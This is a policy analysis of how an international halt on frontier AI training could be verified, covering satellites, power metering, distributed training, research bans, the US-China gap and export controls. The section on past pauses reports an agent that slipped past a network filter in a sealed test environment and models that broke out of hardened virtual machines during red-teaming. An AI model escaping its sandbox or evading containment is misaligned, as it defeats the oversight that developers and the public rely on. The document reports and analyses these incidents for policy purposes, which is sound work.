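Satellite images are the obvious place to start because governments can take them without asking permission. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends them as a check on building permits and company statements. Analysts recognize a data center mostly by its cooling equipment, and small sites have little of it. The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's descriptions with the time each cluster would take to reach the 10^24 FLOP cap at 50% utilisation.

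| H100-equivalents | Power | What shows from outside | Time to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or big chillers on a fairly small building | 2 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | 3 weeks |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning; fits in a 12-metre container | 7½ months |

Joshua Clymer built a program that looks for data centers in satellite images. In his test, it found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies can presumably do better than one researcher's program. But if roughly 10 megawatts is the smallest site they can detect, a cluster too small to notice could exceed MIRI's cap in a few days, though it would need over three years to repeat Grok 4's training. Satellites could therefore help enforce a cap near the 2025 frontier, but not one as low as MIRI's.

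These figures are for owners who aren't hiding their clusters. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could rule out deliberately concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the larger ones would be difficult to hide. Their electricity use is one reason. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, put the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts, but note that some naval reactors produce more, so a state might manage without the public grid. Some people have suggested that states could put clusters under the sea. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) describes the feasibility of this at frontier scale as unclear and examines whether heat, sound or images would reveal the clusters.

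The AI Futures Project has tried to estimate how much computing power a cheating government could hide. Its scenario *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends that the United States and China act to delay superintelligence until 2040. The project assumes that China begins diverting chips a year before a deal and that American officials do their job well. Under those assumptions, the project gives an 80% chance, quoted in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, that China could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without leaving unambiguous evidence. Its median estimate is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before accounting for the chance that the chips are found later.

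That median fits the range only if the world has more than 100 million H100-equivalents, about twice today's stock, presumably because the scenario's deal comes some years from now. With today's stock of about 50 million, the range would be 50,000 to 700,000. A secret project of that size could repeat Grok 4's training in two and a half weeks to eight months. Members of the project behind the scenario disagreed about this part of it and remain very uncertain, so the figures are best read as careful guesses.

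Nobody can say with much confidence how soon other governments would find such a project. Their best chance is probably that someone tells them about it. Scher and Thiergart consider human sources, including spies, whistleblowers and interviews, highly feasible and ready for use within a year. A cluster of 50,000 chips needs builders, electricians, technicians and researchers, and any of them might report it in exchange for a reward and asylum. But a government can choose people it trusts and threaten the rest, so months or years might pass before anyone came forward, and the training run could be over by then.

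### Training spread over many small sites

A developer could also avoid building a large cluster by using low-communication training, which spreads the work across several sites. Each site trains its own copy of the model for a while, then sends the others a compressed summary of what changed. Because the sites don't constantly exchange results, they can be far apart and use ordinary internet connections instead of fast networks.

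Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, simulated how much computation distributed training could achieve if every site stayed within MIRI's 16-chip limit. Hardware costing $1.6 million could pass 10^24 FLOP, the agreement's cap. Passing 10^25 would take $31 million, and passing 10^26 would take $3.8 billion. Costs rise this steeply because the method becomes less efficient as the number of sites grows. Rahman works at MIRI, so he has no obvious reason to exaggerate this gap in its proposal.

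Public training runs of this kind have been much smaller. The largest, Covenant-72B, used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about half of MIRI's cap and a thousandth of Grok 4's total. Rahman's simulation extrapolates from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model to configurations with hundreds or thousands. The results also depend heavily on connection speed. Rahman estimates that a developer would need about 4,700 sites to reach 10^26 FLOP, while Parshall assumes faster connections and estimates between 120 and 300. The $3.8 billion cost is therefore not a dependable barrier.

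*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that if distributed training keeps improving, governments could lose the ability to detect frontier training runs within a decade. It discusses a critic who overstates the present difficulty by regarding AI as ordinary distributed computing, which a government could govern only by controlling all of it. A serious project still needs AI chips, and it needs more of them if they are spread out, because that wastes computation. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* cites an estimate that training one frontier model on phones and personal computers instead would take 5% to 10% of all those in the world, which nobody could organise secretly. Rahman therefore ranks chip tracking among the best defences, along with whistleblowers, limits on the memory of unregistered hardware, and ordinary police work.

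Parshall looked at whether electricity use would reveal small sites. With cooling, 16 H100s draw about 26 kilowatts day and night, as much as 20 American homes. A site with its own electricity meter would stand out, because most businesses use far less power at night. Utilities already find loads of this size. In British Columbia, cannabis growers were stealing power at some 4,000 sites by Parshall's estimate. Each site used about as much as a 16-chip cluster, and the local utility cut the theft by over 80%.

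A cluster would be harder to spot inside a factory or office block that uses much more electricity than the cluster does, and Parshall estimates that 235,000 American sites could conceal one. But a big project would need many such sites, and inspectors would have to find only one. If a run of 10^26 FLOP were spread over about 130 sites, fewer than 3,000 random inspections a year would have a 95% chance of finding at least one within two years. By comparison, American workplace-safety officials carry out about 30,000 inspections a year.

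Smaller runs are harder to catch. A run of 10^25 FLOP needs only 13 sites, and inspectors would have to make 24,000 visits a year to catch it. By the same arithmetic, a run that barely exceeded MIRI's cap would need one or two sites, and catching it would take about 100,000 visits a year. Random inspections would be a poor way to enforce such a low cap, though they might deter anyone planning a run a hundred times larger.

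Parshall's method also relies on accurate meter readings and on officials who want to find the cluster. The American government could use it against an American company or a criminal group. It could learn little this way about a cluster that the Chinese government was hiding, because the Chinese government would control the meters. Koopmanschap and Barten also leave open how each government would check the other's domestic policing.

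### How much doubt to accept

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests. Seismographs couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the two sides needed some inspections on the ground. Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year and the United States wanted seven. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests.

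*Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026, War on the Rocks) draws lessons from this for AI. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept, not findings by seismologists. The same will be true of AI, since no combination of satellites, meters and informers will rule out a hidden cluster. Someone will have to decide whether a 5% chance of missing one is acceptable, and people who think a single superintelligence could kill everyone will want a much lower chance than people who mainly want warning of what a rival is building.

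Daley mainly argues that solving one verification problem can make another worse. Inspectors who learn enough to be sure that a cluster is legal may also learn its owner's secrets. If the owner restricts what they see, some doubt remains, and domestic opponents of the agreement can use that doubt to demand more access. Better AI tools for analysing the inspectors' data don't resolve this, because they reveal more secrets as well as more violations. The problem would be severe under MIRI's agreement, which lets both governments see every finding. A full register of clusters would also serve as a list of targets if relations broke down.

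Daley considers a milder agreement, in which the United States and China would declare and monitor large training runs but could still carry them out. Each would get some warning of the other's progress. This is easier to accept because failing to detect a run matters less. But he thinks even this would appeal only to governments that don't expect a small lead to become permanent, since a country that expects to win decisively has little reason to warn its rival.

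An AI treaty could also follow the 1963 test ban treaty and cover only what governments can check. If it banned only clusters large enough for satellites to find, a hidden site just below 10,000 H100s could perform about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP in a year, a third of the compute used to train Grok 4. Such a treaty would allow far more than MIRI wants, and several hidden sites might work together. But it would rule out training runs much larger than today's.

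### Would a cap on computation cap ability?

Suppose inspectors enforced the cap of 10^24 FLOP perfectly. AI could still improve, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability has fallen about threefold a year. At that rate, after *t* years a run at the cap would be worth 10^24 × 3^*t* of today's FLOP. It would match Grok 4 when

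10^24 × 3^*t* = 5 × 10^26

*t* = log 500 ÷ log 3 ≈ 5.7 years

The 16-chip limit would weaken in the same way. With a threefold gain each year, one chip would do the work of 16 after about two and a half years.

Progress would presumably slow if governments restricted research. After corresponding with the MIRI agreement's drafters, Rahman assumed that algorithms would still become 50% more efficient each year under a halt. The table compares the two rates.

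| Yearly gain in efficiency | Run at the cap matches Grok 4 | Run at the cap matches GPT-6 Astra | One chip does the work of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold (recent trend) | 5.7 years | 6.2 years | 2.5 years |
| 1.5-fold (assumed under a halt) | 15 years | 17 years | 7 years |

Matching Grok 4 wouldn't be a disaster in itself, since people already use it. A hidden cluster using the same algorithms would be a bigger concern. In one year, 50,000 H100s could perform about 8 × 10^26 FLOP, nearly as much as Astra's training took. If algorithms had first improved threefold a year for two years, that run would be equivalent to 7 × 10^27 FLOP with today's algorithms, more than seven times Astra's total.

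A smooth threefold trend is a simplification. Scher and colleagues point out that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone reduced the computation needed about sevenfold, equal to nearly two years of average progress. Another such discovery could make an agreement's limits outdated before anyone could change them. However, Scher (2026) cites evidence in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that several of the most important improvements work differently at small and large scales. Some gains measured on huge training runs might therefore be smaller for runs under the cap, and a halt on large runs would make such improvements harder to discover.

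Governments could respond by lowering the cap every year, as Yudkowsky and Miotti both proposed. This would work for a while, but the smallest cluster worth monitoring would shrink too, from 16 chips to one and eventually to an ordinary home computer. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try.

### Restricting research

This is why MIRI would restrict research as well as computation. If algorithms stopped improving, the limits on computation could stay where they were. Scher and colleagues worry about steady progress and sudden leaps, and also about a different kind of AI that needs far less computation than today's. Counting chips would be of little use if that kind of AI were developed.

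Research is harder to observe than training. A study by Peter Barnett, which Scher cites, found that about half of the improvements used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, came from experiments that used less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster that small. But ideas that work in small experiments often fail in large ones, so researchers who wanted to be sure an idea worked would eventually need more chips, which would make them easier to notice.

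Scher lists 28 measures that could help governments enforce a ban. For secret projects, he puts most hope in whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work. Rewards for whistleblowers could follow the example of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. At known AI companies, inspectors could work on site, as they have at American nuclear power plants since 1978, and software could scan the companies' code for forbidden research.

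One measure would make secret discoveries harder to use by having inspectors review every training run on a monitored cluster for methods that nobody had published or approved. A secret team might find a better algorithm on a few hidden chips, but it couldn't use that algorithm on a big declared cluster without revealing it. The team would have to train on its own hidden chips, so the ban on research and the search for hidden clusters would reinforce each other.

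Scher roughly estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers could advance frontier AI, which is a manageable number. Most people and companies obey the law, and investors would leave an illegal field. He guesses that frontier research effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, but calls the figure speculative.

Many people will object to a government deciding which ideas computer scientists may pursue. Scher acknowledges that officials could misuse these powers to repress opponents, spy on people or suppress legitimate research. Some of his measures are easy to dislike, including sting operations and lie detectors, which scientists have not shown to be reliable for screening. Rewarding whistleblowers does much less harm than putting monitoring software on every researcher's computer, so a government that cared about civil liberties could adopt only the less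 harmful measures, though this would somewhat reduce confidence in compliance.

It is also hard to say what research the ban should cover. Nobody can reliably predict what research will lead to, and a method for making AI safer may also make it more useful. A narrow ban would miss important discoveries, but widening it would prohibit a lot of harmless work. MIRI says it wants the narrowest ban that would do the job, but whoever writes the list would still have to decide which research to include.

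Finally, the ban might not work well enough. If algorithms still improved by 50% a year, as Rahman assumes, the cap would lose most of its effect within about 15 years, but MIRI expects that the halt may have to last for decades. Governments would then also need to lower the cap. Even so, slowing algorithmic progress from threefold to 50% a year would provide almost ten more years, which could matter a great deal if safety researchers used them well.

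The AI Futures Project also restricts research, but unlike MIRI, it would let monitored computing power keep growing while governments hold algorithms back. Its reasoning is that a secret project can copy new algorithms from the outside world more easily than it can get chips, so progress that comes from more chips leaves the secret project further behind. *Additional research for Plan A* mentions an objection from Tom Davidson, who calls the extra chips "dry tinder" because companies could turn all of them to AI research at once if the agreement collapsed. MIRI's low cap avoids some of that danger, although MIRI too would leave existing chips in place.

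### When AI does the research

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a halt on training is enough only until AI can do a substantial share of AI research. There is good reason to think this point is close or has already passed.

METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reported on 20 November 2026 that public models could complete, about half the time, some software tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. In March 2025 the figure was about one hour. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually matched or outperformed the skilled people it tested. Amodei's September account of AI systems helping to build their successors is consistent with these results.

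This does not show that AI can do all the work of AI research. METR's tasks are mostly software work, while research also involves deciding which questions are worth pursuing. In June, Scher wrote that humans still mattered at the leading companies but expected the balance to shift within several years. There is also no agreed threshold for "substantial". But a government that signed the agreement today could not safely assume that the models it left running were unable to advance AI research.

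How much this undermines a training halt depends partly on whether research is limited by ideas or by chips. If progress depends on large experiments, AI systems doing research on a small hidden cluster would be held back much as human researchers would be. If good ideas and small experiments can produce much of the progress, thousands of these systems could improve algorithms quickly while everyone obeyed the limits on training. Scher says there is no public answer, and researchers who have studied the question disagree.

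Controls on inference would address the danger more directly. Companies already use automated filters to block some harmful uses of their models, and they could fairly easily block AI research too. Proving to foreign inspectors that the filters covered every request would be much harder, and users might disguise their work to get past them. A stricter rule would let chips run only approved models. But no test can establish that a model is incapable of AI research, and similar technical locks on films and music have a poor record.

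These controls would be far more intrusive than a limit on training. Software would have to read people's requests to AI systems and the systems' replies, though companies could set it to report only suspected violations. Scher notes that monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring human researchers. That is true when the systems are working alone, but less so when they are talking to a person.

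Inference controls also cover only monitored chips. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training one, and Scher doubts that AI companies could keep a capable state from stealing their models. While humans do the research, a secret project needs rare experts as well as chips, and any of those experts might report it. Once AI can do the research, a stolen model can replace the experts, and governments looking for the project lose many potential informants.

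## What a one-sided stop would do to the balance between the two countries

A government that doubts it can verify an agreement could still stop on its own, hoping that its rival would follow or that a delay would be worthwhile anyway. How much the United States would lose by doing this depends on how far ahead it is. Most estimates from 2026 put the best Chinese models four to nine months behind the best American ones, though some news reports suggest the gap has almost closed.

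### The lead in months

Analysts usually measure the American lead by how long ago an American company released a model as good as the best Chinese one. In April 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest Chinese model it had examined. CAISI (2026) found the model about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own results suggested a gap closer to two months. Although CAISI belongs to one of the two rival governments, its figure is the better one, because DeepSeek picked which tests to report, while CAISI chose its tests beforehand and included some that aren't public.

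An eight-month gap can mean a large difference in ability. By CAISI's scale, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 would solve a task about 93% of the time if DeepSeek V4 would solve it half the time.

The gap then narrowed. On 16 June the Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that it matched an American model from six months earlier overall and one from four months earlier at hacking. Britain's AI Security Institute put the leading Chinese open-weight models (ones that anybody can download) four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten for most of 2025, NDTV reports. Epoch AI found that the gap since 2023 had averaged seven months and stayed between four and 14.

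The gap between the best American and Chinese models seems to have widened again in the autumn. *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, reports that on 8 December the best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, scored 47 points on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65. In January the gap was four points. The change partly reflects a new version of the index, which gives more weight to unpublished questions and long, complicated tasks. But the gap also grew from 12 points to 18 in a little over a month, as the best American score rose by seven points and the best Chinese score by one. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) puts the gap at up to nine months.

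| Estimate | Period | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Average since 2023 | 7 |
| British institute, via NDTV | Most of 2025 | 6 to 10 |
| CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 8 |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 6 (hacking: 4) |
| British institute, via NDTV | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 |
| Ahmed | November 2026 | Up to 9 |

Gaps measured in percentages, by contrast, have narrowed. Scientific American describes a report that found Chinese models nearly 20 percentage points behind on one benchmark in 2023 and roughly level a year later. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June 2026, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts it at around 3% by October.

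These figures are hard to reconcile with a gap of 18 points out of 65, which is more than a quarter. The choice of tests probably explains much of the difference. On one school mathematics contest in CAISI's July assessment, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview 99.5%, because the test had become too easy to separate them. On an unpublished test of rewriting software in another programming language, they scored 42% and 80%. An average that includes many easy tests will make any two strong models look similar, so the estimates in months are a better guide to the effect of a one-sided stop.

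The estimated gap in months between American and Chinese models also depends on the method. Companies release models at intervals, and the best Chinese model usually scores between two American ones. The gap looks longer when counted from the older American model than from the newer one, so a difference of a month or two between estimates means little. scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, prefers to fit a smooth curve to each country's results and compare the curves, as CAISI does.

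### Shares of computing power

The gap in computing power is much larger, about nine to one by Parrack's estimate. China has about 5% of the chips in Epoch's count, and would have only 22% even if it also owned every chip that Epoch assigned to small or unknown owners. Huxiu cites an estimate that one leading American lab has computing power equal to 1.8 million Nvidia B300 chips, more than 36 times as much as DeepSeek has. Private investment in AI was 23 times higher in the United States than in China in 2025, according to Caixin Global (2026).

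Chinese models have so far performed well with less computation. In Epoch AI's data, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max scored 145 on an index of general ability in September 2025, close to the 147 scored by xAI's Grok 4, though it used an estimated thirtieth of the training computation. Both estimates of computation are very rough, but a country with a ninth of the chips clearly doesn't have to develop AI at a ninth of the speed.

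China also spreads its chips across many companies. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three leading American companies with dozens of strong Chinese ones. Washington could therefore stop most of the American frontier by regulating three firms, while Beijing would have to regulate many more to stop most of China's. However, none of the Chinese companies now has enough chips to match the American leaders.

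### How much time a stop would buy

MIRI guesses that China would catch up in around six months if the United States paused alone, which is in the middle of the 2026 estimates. Amodei gives a slightly longer figure, writing that American companies are "rarely more than 6-12 months ahead of Chinese models".

But a lead of six months means only that American companies were at China's present level six months ago. China will need six months to cover the same ground only if it moves as fast as they did. Suppose the United States leads by *L* months and would have built a dangerous model in *T* months if it had carried on. If China progresses at a fraction *r* of the American speed, it builds that model after (*T* + *L*) ÷ *r* months, and the American stop delays the danger by

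(*T* + *L*) ÷ *r* − *T* months

The table takes a lead of six months and a dangerous model 12 months away.

| China's speed compared with America's | China draws level after | Dangerous model arrives after | Delay gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 6 months | 18 months | 6 months |
| Three quarters | 8 months | 24 months | 12 months |
| Half | 12 months | 36 months | 24 months |

China has roughly kept pace since 2023, which favours the first row. But it could learn from new American models during that time, and a stop would end that supply. With fewer chips, it might also find advancing the frontier harder than following it. Estimates based on the latest Artificial Analysis scores vary widely. MiniMax would need three or four months to gain 18 points at the recent American rate, but more than a year and a half at the recent Chinese rate. Both rates come from a few weeks of releases, so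 neither estimate is a forecast.

China might catch up sooner if American researchers moved abroad and took their methods with them, or if Beijing saw an opportunity and pooled the country's chips. Six months still seems a fair guess for how long China would take to draw level, though the world might gain more time than that. None of these comparisons include American companies' unreleased models. If the companies could keep using them, the effective American lead would be longer.

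The time gained might not be used well, because the first dangerous model would come from a Chinese company that had not agreed to stop. People who mainly fear losing control of AI would gain a few months, but those who mainly fear Chinese dominance would consider this the worst available outcome. To avoid that outcome, Lifland, who wants the United States to pause first, would let American companies resume if negotiations fail. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* also suggests that starting with domestic rules may be good, although the group's scenario, *AI 2040*, puts international coordination first.

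### What real pauses have cost

American companies have already stopped parts of their work. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent working on a search task in a test environment that was meant to be sealed got around a network filter and contacted a public chatbot. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) reports that the company's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes and that human reviewers received it three minutes later. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its strongest models until 1 October, but ChatGPT and the service it sells to other businesses kept running. The company also abandoned the training run that had produced the agent and planned to start a new one.

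The newspaper counted this as OpenAI's second pause in three months. The earlier pause followed the Hugging Face incident, which Sam Altman called the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

OpenAI lost eleven days and abandoned a run, but it got better containment. *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes moving training and evaluation into an offline environment and having OpenAI's strongest models attack the barriers. The models found ways to break out of hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and pass messages between tasks meant to be separate. OpenAI then resumed frontier training.

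The pause did no visible harm to the American position. Over the following weeks the American lead on the Artificial Analysis index grew, and on 8 December Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held all top ten places. But the companies had probably done much of the training for those models before the pause, so any harm would show up later.

Anthropic's delay was longer but affected less of its work. The company postponed pretraining its next model, the first big stage in which a model learns from an enormous body of text, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It did so to improve its security and the model's alignment, or how reliably the model does what its developers intend. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial", given that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

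The AI Futures Project, however, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low, but doubling it would still give less than a week.

The two numbers differ because six weeks is how late one company will start one training run, while two or three days is how much later AI reaches a dangerous level. That second delay depends on the pace of research, and Anthropic's research didn't stop. Its staff could still run experiments, improve algorithms and refine the models they already had. If better algorithms cut the computation needed to train a given model by two-thirds a year, six weeks of progress would let Anthropic train the same model in January with about 12% less computation. The company mainly loses the help that the new model would have given its researchers during those six weeks.

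AI systems are helping more with AI research. Huxiu reports that Claude now leads 26% of Anthropic's research and development, up from less than 1%, and that the average OpenAI researcher's AI agents do 5.7 working days of work each day, up from half a day. Much of the research would continue if a stop left these agents running.

It also explains why a shorter wait can have a larger effect if companies repeat it for every model. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. Lifland estimates that if the wait stayed in force until AI could do nearly all white-collar work, it would delay that point by about four weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's forecasting model and estimates that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day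 wait by about four months. The effect is limited because researchers carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. All these figures come from one forecasting model, so their agreement isn't independent evidence.

A pause by one company also leaves its competitors free to continue. An article from Fudan University describes a proposal for labs in several countries to pause together, because a lab that stopped alone would fall behind technically and commercially without getting the safety it wanted. A pause by one company would therefore hardly affect America's lead over China, but it would also do little to delay the danger. To delay it by months, the American government would have to stop research at every leading company, and the lead would shrink with each month of the stop.

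### A moratorium on new data centers

Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a moratorium on building data centers in the United States. As a way to slow AI, this is nearly the opposite of a halt on training, because companies could keep using existing clusters for any purpose, including frontier training. The moratorium would have little effect at first, but its effect would grow each year as China and other countries kept building.

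Suppose the United States starts with nine times China's computing power, and China's grows 2.6-fold a year, the recent rate for the world as a whole. If American capacity stood still, China would draw level after

log 9 ÷ log 2.6 ≈ 2.3 years

American capacity would still grow somewhat, because companies could replace old chips in existing buildings with newer ones, whose computation per watt rises about 40% a year. China would then take longer to catch up, about three and a half years, or nearly nine if a shortage of chips held its growth to 1.8-fold a year. American companies could also build in other countries, where they would still own the chips but Washington would have less control over them.

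Foreign governments could easily check a moratorium on building new sites from satellite images, and it would limit the size of future training runs. It might therefore be useful as part of an agreement in which China also stopped building. As a one-sided measure, it would give up a long-term American advantage without preventing a dangerous training run next month. It would also be slow to reverse, because the country would need time to build the sites it had not built during the moratorium.

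### What armed forces and spies would lose

How much a stop would disadvantage a country's military depends on whether it covers only training or also inference. Many government uses of AI need only a finished model. Analysts can use one to translate intercepted messages, search satellite images, summarise reports or plan supply routes, and a model that does these jobs well today will do them just as well next year. Small models that steer drones or recognise vehicles need training, but far less than a frontier model does. Under an agreement like MIRI's, armed forces could keep using existing models and could adapt them within limits.

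Hacking is different because success depends on the other side's capabilities. A model that finds software flaws becomes less useful as defenders fix the flaws it can find, and a rival with a better model can find flaws it missed. The difference between generations is large. When CAISI tested how well models turn known software flaws into working attacks, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 21%, GPT-5.5 41% and Mythos Preview 57%. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, another strong Chinese model, also performed significantly below the newest American ones.

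If the United States froze its models, it might lose its advantage in hacking sooner than its general lead, because GLM-5.2 was only four months behind in hacking. Its advantage in using AI to design new weapons or do AI research would probably suffer in the same way, because a better model might solve problems that a weaker one can't solve at all. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that these same uses could give one country a decisive advantage.

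A halt on training would leave the United States with nine times as many chips for running models as China. It could use more agents to search its own software for flaws and analyse intelligence. More agents can make up for a somewhat weaker model when the work divides into many separate tasks, but not when every copy fails at the same step. If the United States shut down its large clusters completely, it would lose this advantage too, and would lose far more capacity than China would by doing the same.

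China's practice of publishing its models would also limit the American disadvantage. Anyone can download DeepSeek V4 or GLM-5.2, and CAISI tested both on its own servers. If a Chinese open-weight model overtook the frozen American ones, American agencies could copy it and run it on more chips than China has. But the copied model might have hidden faults, and Beijing might well stop publishing once its models were the best in the world.

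If China stopped alone, it would lose less at first because it has fewer large clusters to give up. But it would then fall further behind as fast as the United States advanced, and its armed forces would have worse models and fewer chips than America's. Under a joint halt, each side would keep roughly what it had. The United States would lose the chance to extend its lead, and China would find it much harder to close the gap.

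### Stop or race

The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject the usual argument for racing, partly because it leaves out how much racing raises the risk of disaster. That argument treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does best by racing alone and worst by stopping alone, and both would rather stop together than race together. Each is better off racing whatever the other does, so both race.

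Suppose the United States and China each choose once whether to race or stop, without seeing the other's choice. If only one races, it gains 1 and the other loses *d*. If both stop, each gains *s*. If both race, neither gets ahead, so each gets 0. If either races, there is a probability *p* of a catastrophe, in which case each country loses *C* instead of receiving the payoffs above.

If the other country stops, stopping is worth *s*, while racing is worth (1 − *p*) − *pC*. Stopping is therefore the better reply when

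*p* > (1 − *s*) ÷ (1 + *C*)

If a joint stop is worth half as much as winning (*s* = 0.5) and a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good (*C* = 9), the threshold is 0.5 ÷ 10, or 5%. If the catastrophe were 99 times as bad, the threshold would be 0.5%. The table gives one country's average result at two levels of risk, with *d* = 1.

| What happens | 2% risk | 10% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Both stop | 0.50 | 0.50 |
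| This country races, the other stops | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| This country stops, the other races | −1.16 | −1.80 |
| Both race | −0.18 | −0.90 |

When *p* is 2%, this is still a prisoner's dilemma, and a country does better by racing even if the other promises to stop. At 10%, a country prefers to stop if it expects the other to stop. But if it expects the other to race, it still does better by racing (−0.90 against −1.80), since stopping would leave it behind without reducing the danger. This is true for any *p* below 100%. Two governments could therefore keep racing, even if both were very afraid of the danger, because neither trusted the other to stop.

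The higher a country thinks the risk of catastrophe is, the less sure it needs to be that the other will stop too. With these numbers, a country that puts the risk at 10% should stop only if it thinks the other is at least 64% likely to do the same. At 20%, it needs to be only 35% sure. Inspections that leave some doubt may therefore be enough for a government that thinks the risk is high, but not for one that thinks it is barely above the threshold.

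The result changes if two racers are more dangerous than one. This seems likely, since a country with a competitor close behind has less time for safety, and each project is another chance for something to go wrong. Call the risk *p*₁ when one country races and *p*₂ when both do. Stopping is now the better reply even to a country that races if

*p*₂ − *p*₁ > *d*(1 − *p*₁) ÷ *C*

With *p*₁ at 10% and the other numbers unchanged, the second racer would have to add more than ten percentage points of risk. If the two projects were equally dangerous and failed independently, the condition would become *p*₁ > *d* ÷ *C*, or about 11%. A government that believed the condition was met should stop by itself, even without assurance. Below the 5% threshold, a large enough extra danger from a second racer makes the game chicken, in which each country wants to race only if the other stops. Each then has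 a reason to look committed to racing, which could make a dangerous race more likely.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give reasons to think the risk is high. They list loss of control of AI, its misuse by whoever controls it, preventive war, a series of disruptions that ends in collapse, and a gradual transfer of power to machines. Five independent risks of 2% each would add up to almost 10%, so a government might pass the threshold without finding any one of them very likely. They also argue that a country can influence whether its rival races, which is left out of a game where both countries choose once, at the same time.

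A stop also doesn't have to be permanent. A country with a six-month lead could stop for two months, watch what its rival did and restart while still ahead. In the game, this makes *d*, the loss from stopping alone, much smaller. If *d* were 0.1 instead of 1, a country that saw a 10% risk would need to be only 15% sure that the other would follow. The United States can therefore risk stopping first for a short time, as long as it can restart quickly. China has no lead, so every month it stopped alone would leave it further behind.

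## What export controls do for and against a shutdown

Export controls, the laws that limit which AI chips and chipmaking machines foreigners may buy, give the United States some of its advantage in computing power. They are also the closest thing any government has to the chip tracking a shutdown would need, because they already require sellers to find out where large numbers of chips are going. But the United States designed them to slow China, so they are an awkward starting point for an agreement between the two countries.

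### How the controls work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, decides which chips and machines need an export licence and who gets one. The rules still apply after a chip's first sale, so a company in Singapore needs a licence to resell an Nvidia server to China. They also cover chips that foreign factories make with American technology, including TSMC's most advanced chips.

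BIS sorts chips mainly by "total processing performance" (TPP). This is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. For an H100 working with 8-bit numbers:

1,979 × 8 = 15,832

Chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more need a US licence for export to China. TPP is a chip's speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. A chip usually runs half as fast with numbers twice as long, so its TPP is about the same at either length, and a manufacturer can't get under the limit by quoting a different precision. Some slower chips with high performance per square millimetre also need a licence, because a buyer could otherwise link many small chips to do the work of a big one.

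A company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China needs a licence even if it puts the chips in another country. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* (2026) dates this rule to November 2023. BIS (2026) confirmed in guidance on 31 May that the rule still applied, but it didn't order data centers to stop using unlicensed chips they already had.

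Other rules restrict the machines and materials that China would need to make its own chips. The Dutch government has never let ASML sell China an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, and the Netherlands and Japan have restricted some older kinds of equipment since 2023. The United States restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory in December 2024. Restrictions on machines affect China for longer than restrictions on chips, because a chip is obsolete within a few years but a good machine can make chips for decades.

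### Four years of changing rules

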